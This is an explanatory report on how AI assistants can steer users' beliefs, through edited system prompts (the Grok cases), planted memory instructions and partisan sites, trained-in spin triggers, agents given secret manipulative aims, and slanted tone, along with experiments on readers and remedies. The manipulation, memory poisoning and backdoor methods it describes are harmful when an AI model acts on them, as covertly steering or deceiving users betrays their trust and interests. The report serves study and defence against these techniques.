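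Organisations can also search their email, chat messages and web traffic for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt filled in. Microsoft suggests looking for prompts that contain words such as "remember", "trusted source", "in future conversations" or "cite". Individuals can check their browser history, or hover over a button to see where it leads before clicking.

A match in an email log shows only that the message arrived, and one in a click log shows that someone opened the link. Only an entry in memory shows that the assistant saved the instruction. Harmless prompts will also match, since "remember to cite your sources" contains two of the search words. An empty memory doesn't prove that the assistant never saved the instruction, because the user may have cleared it.

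### The changes to Grok's instructions

An operator can change a service's answers for all its users at once. Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, provides several documented cases.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed because the claims were unrelated to their questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which, according to its statement in IT-Online, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change had bypassed the existing review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

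PolitiFact recounts an earlier case in February, when users discovered a manipulation that kept Grok from naming Musk in answers about who spreads misinformation. The May change was easy to notice because the answers were off-topic. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, users would have had much less reason to suspect anything.

#### July 2025

In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as long as it could substantiate them. Fortune (2025) reported an apparent tilt to the right after the change.

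Late on 7 July, a separate software update brought old instructions back into use. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies before xAI disabled it, 16 hours after the update. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said it experimented with the instructions, including removing parts of them, and traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as not afraid to offend politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

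The result went far beyond steering, but two of the three lines read like ordinary style advice. Investigators who obtain a system prompt should therefore test its instructions about tone as well as the openly political ones.

Outsiders could not have repeated xAI's experiments from its published prompts. The software developer Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was missing from the history of those prompts. A published prompt is useful evidence of what an operator intended, but it may not match the one in use.

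The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes an outside test that used old system prompts. New York Times reporters gave the prompts to Grok through its API and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, xAI's changes had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

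This is strong evidence that the prompts caused the shift, as long as the reporters used the same model throughout and the prompts were complete. Some answers also changed in substance. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under a May prompt and named the left under a July one.

#### A slant that nobody had written down

Grok 4 had another problem that month. When users asked what it thought, the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that. This didn't come from an instruction in its prompt or from a planted web page. xAI acknowledged the problem in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) and added a line to the prompt that required independent analysis. The company also said it was working on a fix to the model itself, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

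Switching off search would probably have removed the slant, and an investigator might then have blamed the web pages. The search terms, if the service displays them, are a better clue because they show what the model searched for.

### Slant from training

Someone can also build a slant into a model during training. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes what it calls "spinned" models. One kind summarised news normally unless an article mentioned a chosen name, in which case it wrote a positive summary that still fitted the article. During training, a second model scored each summary for positive sentiment, and the summariser learned to raise that score while still doing its ordinary task. Performance on the hidden aim rose by 20% to 30%, while standard measures of accuracy stayed about the same. The slant could also pass to other models built from the spinned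 one.

A test whose prompts never include the chosen name will miss this kind of slant. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed checking a list of candidate names to see whether the model treats any of them differently. This resembles a paired-prompt test in which only the name changes, and it works only if the chosen name is on the list.

Their models were small by today's standards, but later researchers trained hidden triggers into much larger ones. For example, Asad and colleagues tested the 72-billion-parameter model with the first-name trigger, which produced false answers rather than slanted ones. In both cases, researchers built the models for experiments, so this work shows that the method is possible, but it doesn't show that any company's live service contains such a trigger.

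Training data can also slant a model when nobody is targeting it. A study published in Nature in May 2026 found that American models can pick up government influence from training text in other languages. In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT said in English that China is generally not considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that whether it is one depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots.

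### Repeating governments' restrictions on speech

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, looked for a similar pattern in English. For its study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), it gave ten models seven kinds of request. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five countries that enforce laws against political criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and five places that do not, such as Chile and Japan. The Board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

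When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. A refusal withholds content and is not steering in itself, but the answers to the opinion questions are closer to it. The models refused these questions about equally often for both groups, but when they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting restrictive governments than permissive ones. They often cited the legal and physical risks to the protester rather than any merit of the government.

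The Board reached the models through an API, with the same short system prompt each time and the cloud companies' optional content filters switched off. This suggests that the cause lies in the models themselves rather than in a chat app's memory or system prompt. People who use the apps may therefore see more or fewer refusals than the Board did. The Board could not determine whether the cause was the training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a combination.

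Some of the caution may be reasonable. The flyer was for a protest in the country, and nothing in the prompt showed that the request came from Australia, so a model could assume the user was in Bangkok and at risk of arrest. That explanation works less well for the limericks, which are also included in the 14% and 34% figures. Stating in the prompt that the user lives in Brisbane would help separate concern for the user's safety from deference to the government.

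The models' own explanations don't help much. Some explanations cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote a critical flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board warns that such explanations don't reliably show why a model behaved as it did. Microsoft advises asking an assistant why it recommends a suspicious product. The assistant's references are worth checking, but its stated reason is also weak evidence.

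### Partisan sites in answers about elections

A service can also repeat a slant from the pages it retrieves. In September 2026, two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote in Politico about an audit of seven chatbots. The chatbots cited "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that pose as local news, in 48.2% of 168 responses, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). The share ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one response mentioned that the source was partisan.

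The 48.2% figure almost certainly overstates how often voters see these sites. NewsGuard based its questions on candidates and issues that 12 such sites had recently covered, which made the sites unusually likely to appear in the search results. The percentages also imply that each chatbot was asked only 24 questions, so a single response changes a chatbot's score by about four points. The audit also counted citations rather than slant, and a chatbot that cites a partisan site for the date of a debate hasn't necessarily given a slanted answer.

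The chatbots cited left-leaning sites about three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts noted that this may be because the left-leaning sites post more often, rather than because the chatbots are biased. A chatbot with no preference could produce the same ratio if those sites had published three times as many relevant articles. Comparing the number of citations per relevant article on each side would test this.

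A broader study by Forum AI is even harder to interpret. It found that four chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). An accurate, balanced answer that cited a poor source would seem to count as a failure, so we can't tell from the figure how many answers were biased.

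#### When someone does have an aim

Sometimes the sites an answer cites provide better evidence of manipulation than the answer does. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. The answer opened with the claim that the Democrat Sean McCann had the most detailed published plan, citing a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 of the Beacon's stories were about McCann. A security firm linked the site to 36 others, which mostly promote Democrats. NPR could not find out who runs them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites.

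The Beacon's source code, which readers rarely see but software can read, labels its stories as news articles. This suggests that its operators wanted search engines or chatbots to treat it as a news outlet, but it doesn't show which of the two they had in mind.

Even a clear attempt to influence chatbots may fail. In March 2025, NewsGuard said that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was flooding the web with false claims to influence chatbots rather than readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked popular chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on newer false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries above search results were less reliable.

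In the Michigan case, ChatGPT's statement about McCann may be true, since a candidate can have both a detailed plan and a deceptive website promoting it. To find out whether the Beacon changed the answer, an investigator would have to give the model the same search results several times with that page and several times without it, then compare how often McCann came first.

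## Testing whether readers are moved

A shift in a model's answer harms a reader only if it changes what they believe and they end up worse off by acting on that belief. The EU's ban on manipulative AI likewise applies only when significant harm occurs or is likely. A patient who gets a slanted answer about the relapse trial may ignore the words "good news", look at the two counts and ask a doctor anyway. Another patient may refuse or accept a treatment because the answer left out one fact. A slant score doesn't measure this difference in how patients respond, so testers need experiments on readers.

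### Designing the experiment

For the relapse trial, a reader experiment could go as follows:

1. The tester writes a neutral answer and a steered one, and checks that both state the same facts.
2. Before seeing either, each reader estimates from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the treatment prevents relapse, and separately rates how sure they are of that estimate.
3. The tester assigns each reader to one of the answers at random, so that the two groups differ only by chance.
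4. Readers give both ratings again and say whether they would take the treatment.
5. Only then does the tester ask whether the answer seemed to favour one side, because asking earlier would put readers on their guard.
6. Some weeks later, readers repeat the ratings.

The effect is the difference between two changes:

*Reader effect = (after − before) with the steered answer − (after − before) with the neutral answer*

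Suppose average belief in the treatment starts at 50 and rises to 60 among readers of the neutral answer and 66 among readers of the steered one. The effect of steering is 6 points, not 16, because the trial is real evidence and should move readers somewhat. Readers need to rate their confidence separately, because an over-certain answer could leave their estimate at 60 but make them much surer of it, and so less likely to check. Whether the 6-point effect is harmful depends on what the evidence supports. If a careful statistician would say 66, the steered readers have the more accurate belief.

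Small effects require many readers. Researchers usually express an effect, *d*, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold:

*Readers per group ≈ 15.7 / d²*

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 390 readers per group, and detecting one of 0.034 requires about 13,600. Asking readers to rate their beliefs beforehand reduces the number needed, because these ratings predict much of the variation in their later ones. If the before and after ratings correlate at 0.8, the study needs only about a third as many readers.

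### Six wordings of the same claim

*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) tested different wordings of short factual claims. Its dataset, FrameRef, contains claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. A language model restated each claim in five ways: crediting it to an unnamed authority, presenting it as widely accepted, associating it with prestige, using emotional language, and using sensational language. A second model rejected versions that changed the main assertion.

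The human study used 40 claims, half of them false, in the original wording and all five framings. Each of 120 people judged whether 20 items were accurate, without looking anything up. They accepted 70% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones. Acceptance of false claims varied with the framing (p = 0.038), while acceptance of true claims didn't vary reliably (p = 0.23). The p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if framing had no effect.

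This is fairly weak evidence that framing makes falsehoods more believable. The test shows only that belief differed somewhere among the six wordings, and some framings may have reduced it. On unfamiliar topics, people accepted 44% of false claims presented as widely accepted, compared with 52% of those in the original wording. The test also treats all judgments as independent, although each person made 20 of them and each false claim was judged 60 times. Allowing for that could easily raise the p-value from 0.038 to above the usual threshold of 0.05. Finally, it would take a direct comparison to show that framing affects true and false claims differently, because a clear result for false claims and an unclear one for true claims don't prove it.

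Familiarity with a topic brought more confident errors. The table shows this for false claims in their original wording.

| Familiarity with the topic | False claims accepted | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 52% | 1.5 |
| Medium | 59% | 3.2 |
| High | 66% | 4.5 |

Since this happened without any added framing, it isn't itself a framing effect. People also rated their familiarity with the topic after judging the claim, so some may have felt they knew the topic because they had just accepted the claim.

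Even these rewrites didn't always keep the facts fixed. In one example from the dataset, the original sentence gives Stevie Ray Vaughan's birthplace as Dallas, Texas. The emotional version drops the city and adds his profession, with Texas as the birthplace of the "legendary blues guitarist". The participants also judged isolated sentences rather than answers from an assistant, so the study can't show whether people read an AI's wording differently.

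### Confident explanations and missed errors

Tone can affect how carefully people check an answer even if it doesn't change how much they trust it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (first posted in November 2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 participants one AI explanation of whether the conduct in a pictured scene was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also randomly assigned each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone by changing words such as "perhaps" and "definitely".

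| Tone | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Agreement and trust hardly changed, so a survey measuring only trust would have found no effect. The clearest difference was between hedged and confident explanations. The raw gap of 6.5 points between neutral and confident explanations could be due to chance with groups of this size, although it was statistically significant in the researchers' model, which allows for differences between scenarios.

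The rates in the table probably include the sound explanations. They average 46% across the three tones, but participants caught 39% of the missing steps, 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, an average of 58%. Participants also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so a confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding real errors. Park and colleagues found that the effect of a confident tone was largest for missing steps, which suggests that at least some real errors went unnoticed.

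Participants who overlooked a planted error also trusted the system more than those who noticed one, with average trust ratings of 3.12 and 1.99. People probably overlook more errors in everyday use, since nobody asks them outright whether the reasoning contains one.

### Agents with hidden aims

A stronger test of influence gives the model an aim that conflicts with the user's interests. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University ran such a test with 233 participants and first posted the study in February 2025. It has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (September 2026).

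Participants considered imaginary financial problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four options, discussed them with an agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three agents, all running on GPT-4o. The neutral agent tried to help the user. The manipulative agent had a secret instruction to promote one of the harmful options. The third agent had the same instruction and a list of psychological tactics.

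The table shows how much each manipulative agent multiplied the odds that a participant rated the promoted option above the good one, compared with the neutral agent.

| Agent | Financial problems | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | 5.24 | 5.52 |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 7.96 | 5.71 |

The Standard reports that participants chose bad options "about five to eight times more often", which misreads these odds ratios. If 20% of the neutral group had preferred the promoted option, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise that to about 57%, which is nearly three times as many people and still a very large effect. The list of tactics made no clear difference overall, so an operator wouldn't need expertise in psychology to manipulate people this way.

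However, the experiment didn't isolate tone. The agents could add arguments, leave out drawbacks or make things up, and they had information about each participant's personality. The products had no brand names, and nobody spent their own money. People may resist more when they know the products or have something to lose.

#### Experts and honest arguments

Experts can be just as easy to influence, even when the agent argues honestly. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to analyse data with an AI coding agent and then recommend whether to expand a policy or end it. At four points, the analysis had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. Nobody told the participants about this.

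Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. The agent's randomly assigned lean on the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect, at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). Its leans on the earlier choices may have mattered more. Those leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

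Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were defensible, and some participants may have wanted to save effort. Their explanations are more worrying, because 77% repeated the agent's arguments when asked to justify their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Investigators therefore can't rule out steering just because people say a decision was their own.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

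In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote about social media with a writing assistant slanted toward one view moved toward that view, both in their text and in a later survey. But that experiment, like most since, measured the effect of a single task.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed people for much longer. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, they gave some of the voters a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

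In a separate test during the first four weeks, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. Some got a chatbot instructed to present social media positively, and others got one that gave a balanced view.

| Slanted version | When the researchers measured views | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Covert arguments about basic income for eight weeks | End of the eight weeks | 0.034 |
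| One open conversation about basic income | Immediately afterwards | 0.36 |
| Positive instructions in a discussion of social media | After the discussion | 0.168 |
| The same discussion | Three weeks later | 0.101 |

On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation moved 21% of people to the chatbot's side, while the covert arguments moved about 1%, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

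Most participants rarely encountered the covert arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants given the slanted version never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Rarity explains only part of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations. Assigning people the slanted version raised the share who met its arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those it reached, still far below 0.36. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the subject met more of the arguments, but their views didn't change more.

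Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people had read the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the covert arguments had an effect of 0.099, or about 0.14 after allowing for those the arguments didn't reach. This comparison isn't fully randomised, because it depends on what people chose to discuss, but it suggests that the covert arguments had less effect than the open conversation even when people had read them recently.

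The social media test is closer to the steering an ordinary user would encounter, because the user raised the subject and the chatbot slanted its reply. About 60% of the effect remained after three weeks, though the margin of error is wide (roughly 0.02 to 0.18 standard deviations). The two chatbots probably also chose different facts, so the effect doesn't come from tone alone.

#### Whether users noticed

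Users of the slanted version rated it slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much as other users did and sent about as many messages. These differences are far too small for a company to rely on users to expose a slant.

Explicitly warning people to suspect bias does make a model less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), a model argued against people's misconceptions. Agreement with the misconceptions fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale without a warning, and by 0.86 points after a strong warning that the model was politically biased. The warning therefore removed a little over a quarter of the effect.

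### Tone or added arguments

Large effects in conversation seem to come mostly from what the model argues rather than how confident it sounds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a model or a person, and the people included professional canvassers and world champion debaters. Models changed ratings by about 14 points in the first two experiments, compared with 8 to 10 for elite debaters.

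The models won largely by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which fell to about 12 when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. Under that limit, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The limit reduced persuasion by 4.2 points, so most of the original 14-point effect remained. The limit changed speed, length and number of claims together, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

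Strengthening words didn't explain the models' advantage. The models used fewer of them than the human persuaders did, and fewer hedges, and adjusting for both left their lead unchanged. Tone could still have some effect of its own, since the researchers didn't vary it at random. Asad and colleagues didn't either when they tested which answers student annotators preferred.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Whether people thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

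A tester can separate the effect of tone from the effect of arguments by varying each independently. In the relapse trial, one group of readers would get only the two relapse counts, and another would also learn of a second favourable trial. Half of each group would read a version with a plain tone, and the other half a version with a favourable tone. The table gives invented changes in belief, in points.

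| Tone | Relapse counts only | Counts and a second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | +10 | +18 |
| Favourable | +12 | +21 |

The favourable tone adds 2 points in the first column and 3 in the second, an average of 2.5. The second trial adds 8 or 9 points, depending on the tone. A researcher who compared only the top left and bottom right cells would find an 11-point effect and could easily credit all of it to framing.

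This kind of test works best with fixed texts, because a model in conversation writes something different for each person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) assigned some participants to a conversation and others to a single written message, to compare the two formats. A written message also lets a tester check every fact before anyone reads it.

### Paid experiments and everyday use

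Experiments with paid participants can overstate everyday influence because they guarantee attention to the subject. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real-world influence, and Linch (2026) takes a similar view in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

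Measurements taken right after a conversation can also exaggerate its lasting effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9, but the effect of one short conversation was still detectable.

How much people like advice is a poor guide to how much it influences them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after consulting a chatbot, another person or nobody. They found the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, by contrast, a model increased the amount people gave from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence compared with a non-political chat. That model was instructed to win donations, whereas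 Cheung's chatbot acted as an adviser. The advice in Cheung's study could also have encouraged some people to give and discouraged others, leaving the average unchanged.

Other features of these experiments may lead them to understate everyday influence, and even a 1-point shift could decide a close election. Participants usually talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot, while a real assistant may have a lot of information about its user and repeat a slant for months. Velez and colleagues partly addressed this by letting people get used to their chatbot, but they kept its arguments restrained, and participants knew they were in a study. A company could also train a model to persuade rather than just change its instructions.

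How often a subject comes up also matters much less when the user asks about it directly. A chatbot can bring up basic income only when the conversation allows it, but a patient who asks whether a treatment works will read the answer whichever way it leans. The eight-week result is of little use for judging that patient's case, and the social media test is a better guide. A field experiment would be better still. Volunteers would ask a service their own questions and be randomly assigned answers with neutral or slanted wording but the same facts. The researchers would have to leave out urgent medical questions and show everyone the neutral answer afterwards, since some volunteers might otherwise act on the slanted one.

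## Reducing the effect of framing and tone

Users, operators and developers can all reduce steering. A user can change only the conversation and a few settings. An operator also controls the system prompt and the retrieved text, and a developer can retrain the model. Most remedies take time or money, and several make a model less useful in ways that a test that measures only steering would not detect.

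### What a user can do

A patient who has asked a model "This treatment works, right?" can start a new conversation and ask, "What happened to relapse rates in this trial, and how certain is the result?" The new wording removes the hint about what the patient wants to hear and the assumption that the treatment works. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that such built-in assumptions shifted models' answers on all three of its datasets. Starting a new conversation keeps the model from processing the hopeful question again, but it also removes earlier context, so the patient should restate relevant facts, such as other illnesses, and leave out hopes.

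The patient can also ask the opposite question, such as what the best reasons are to think the treatment doesn't work. Models tend to argue for whichever side the user requests, so comparing the facts in the two answers is more useful than comparing their conclusions. The severe nausea, for instance, may appear only in the second answer. More than two answers are preferable, since answers also vary by chance.

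A third check is to paste a claim into a fresh conversation, without saying where it came from, and ask the model how likely it is to be true. This separates the claim from the confident prose around it. The probability the model gives is a weak guide to whether any single claim is true, so it is best used to decide which of several claims to check first.

Asking the model for an independent view can also help. In *SyPS* (2026), such a request lowered the sycophancy score by 0.196 on one dataset but only 0.042 on another. Paraphrases of the request had similar effects (0.182 and 0.029), so the type of question mattered far more than the exact wording of the request. In the test by Adas and colleagues, raising a model's reasoning effort from medium to high made almost no difference.

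### What an operator can do

An operator can reduce retrieved pages to bare claims before the model answers. One model call turns each page into a list of claims with their sources, and another answers from the list alone. A page that calls a treatment "a clear win for patients" might become "The clinic selling the treatment reports that 12 of 100 treated patients relapsed, against 20 of 100 untreated." This removes the praise and shows who is making the claim. Extraction can't restore evidence that the page left out, which is probably why rewriting Gong and colleagues' persuasive documents in neutral language barely weakened them. The extra step also adds cost and delay, and it can introduce errors, such as overstating a claim by turning "may help" into "helps".

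Separating outside text from instructions helps against commands hidden in that text, which are a different problem from persuasive framing. The operator puts retrieved text in a marked section, tells the model to treat it as evidence, and uses ordinary software to block risky actions, such as saving a memory, until the user approves them. This takes little effort, but the model may still follow a command in the marked section, and the marking doesn't reduce the influence of a persuasive page that contains no command.

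Operators should also let users see and delete memories. Users can stop a planted note from affecting later answers by deleting it, but they first have to look for it and recognise it, for example because it praises an unfamiliar company. Asking users for approval before saving a note catches the problem earlier, though people who get many requests will start approving them without reading them.

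The cheapest remedy is an instruction to ignore presentation. It is unreliable, as the stricter review prompt tested by Li and colleagues showed.

#### How far to trust the documents

Operators also have to decide what the model should do when a document contradicts what it learned in training. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared two instructions across 15 systems. The strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they "appear mistaken". The soft one told it to prefer its own knowledge when documents conflicted with well-known facts. The researchers took questions that each system had answered correctly without documents and added a passage in which they had changed one statement to support a wrong answer.

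The systems adopted the wrong answer more often under the strict instruction, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on three sets of questions. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 did so about 20% of the time under the strict instruction and 8% under the soft one. When the passages were correct, the choice of instruction barely changed average accuracy on the same set.

In a separate test of 500 questions, the strict instruction made two 8-billion-parameter models 14.0 and 9.7 points more likely to replace a right answer with the planted wrong one. It had no detectable compensating benefit when a model had been wrong and the document was right, as the correction rate changed by only −2.1 and +0.1 points.

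Models told to follow mistaken documents predictably made more mistakes, and the strict instruction brought no clear gain to offset them. That may not hold for recent or private information, where the strict instruction makes more sense. For example, a model that relies on its memory over a shop's current price list will quote old prices. RAG-Stress changed facts rather than tone, so it doesn't show whether either instruction reduces steering.

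#### Eighteen remedies for summaries and fact-checking

In their 2025 study, Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, 15 for summaries and three for fact-checking, on three of the small models. Some only changed the prompt, for instance by telling the model to preserve the original sentiment. Others summarised the beginning, middle and end separately, reordered the text, or changed how the software picks each word. The table shows the share of summaries whose framing differed from the source's.

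| Model and texts | No remedy | Best remedy | Worst remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | 14.9% | 18.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | 22.1% | 20.9% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, reviews | 14.5% | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, news | 21.9% | 21.0% | 31.3% |
| Phi-3-mini, reviews | 34.5% | 22.5% | 33.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, news | 26.2% | 24.9% | 34.3% |

Phi-3-mini was the only model that improved substantially, and only on reviews, where all 15 methods helped. The best method had the model explain its word choices as it wrote, and rejected a word if the explanation mentioned flipping the sentiment or ignoring the middle of the text. On Llama-3.2-3B, every method made the framing of reviews less faithful. On news, a simple prompt asking for an unbiased summary worked best for all three models, but the improvement was only about one point.

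Making negative words less likely gave the best result for Llama-3-8B on reviews. The improvement from 14.5% to 13.6% is nine summaries in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The method is also risky because a fair summary of an angry review needs negative words.

That method also raised primacy bias from 7.0% to 18.4%. The study uses this term for summaries that resemble the beginning of a text much more than its middle. Most of the 15 methods aimed to reduce primacy bias, yet it rose in 89 of the 90 combinations of method, model and type of text. The methods themselves may not have caused all of this increase. Five quite different prompts gave Llama-3-8B nearly the same rate on reviews, between 21.8% and 22.9%, so something they shared, such as summary length, may have differed from the baseline.

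In the fact-checking test, models judged real news items and negated versions of them, and scored a point only for getting both right. Alessa and colleagues report that epistemic tagging, which asks the model to label each verdict as high or low confidence, worked best. On news from after the models' training, it raised Phi-3-mini's score from 8% to 29% and Llama-3.2-3B's from 15% to 23%, but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 21% to 19%. Random guessing would score 25%. Llama-3-8B also labelled at least 98% of its verdicts as high confidence, so its labels were almost useless.

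### What a developer can do

#### Training for consistency

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a prompt. In the simplest version, the model first answers a plain question. The developer then adds a remark such as "I believe the answer is B" to the question and trains the model to give its original answer.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four training methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some methods train the model to give the same answer with and without a suggestion in the prompt. Others train its internal calculations to match, including a method from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) that compares which parts of the prompt the model attends to. All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion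 of the kind used in training. On Gemma, the two best methods removed at least three quarters of the effect.

The protection depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When it came at the very end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal calculations removed less than a tenth of the effect. Varying the position during training helped with suggestions at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit for suggestions at the start. Since users often add an opinion after a question, testers should try both positions. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so the study doesn't show how this training affects the tone of their answers.

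*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses slant in whole answers. The researchers gave models matched requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and scored the replies in two ways. One score measures how similar the rhetoric is in the two replies. The other, despite its name, "Helpfulness Consistency", is an average of how fully each reply answers its request.

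Training Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts raised its score for even rhetoric from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3%, respectively. Training and testing used different judge models but the same list of 38 manipulation techniques, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that list. A test with a different design found a smaller improvement, from 82% to 98%, in how equally the model treated opposing requests. The topics came mainly from American and other Western politics, so developers elsewhere would need new topics.

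#### Training for honest uncertainty

Developers can also reward a model for stating the right level of confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model state a confidence *p*, from 0 to 1, after each answer. A right answer earned 2*p* − *p*², and a wrong one earned −*p*². If the answer has a chance *q* of being right, the average reward is:

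*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*²

This is largest when *p* equals *q*. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average if its stated confidence is 60%, but only 0.27 if it is 90%.

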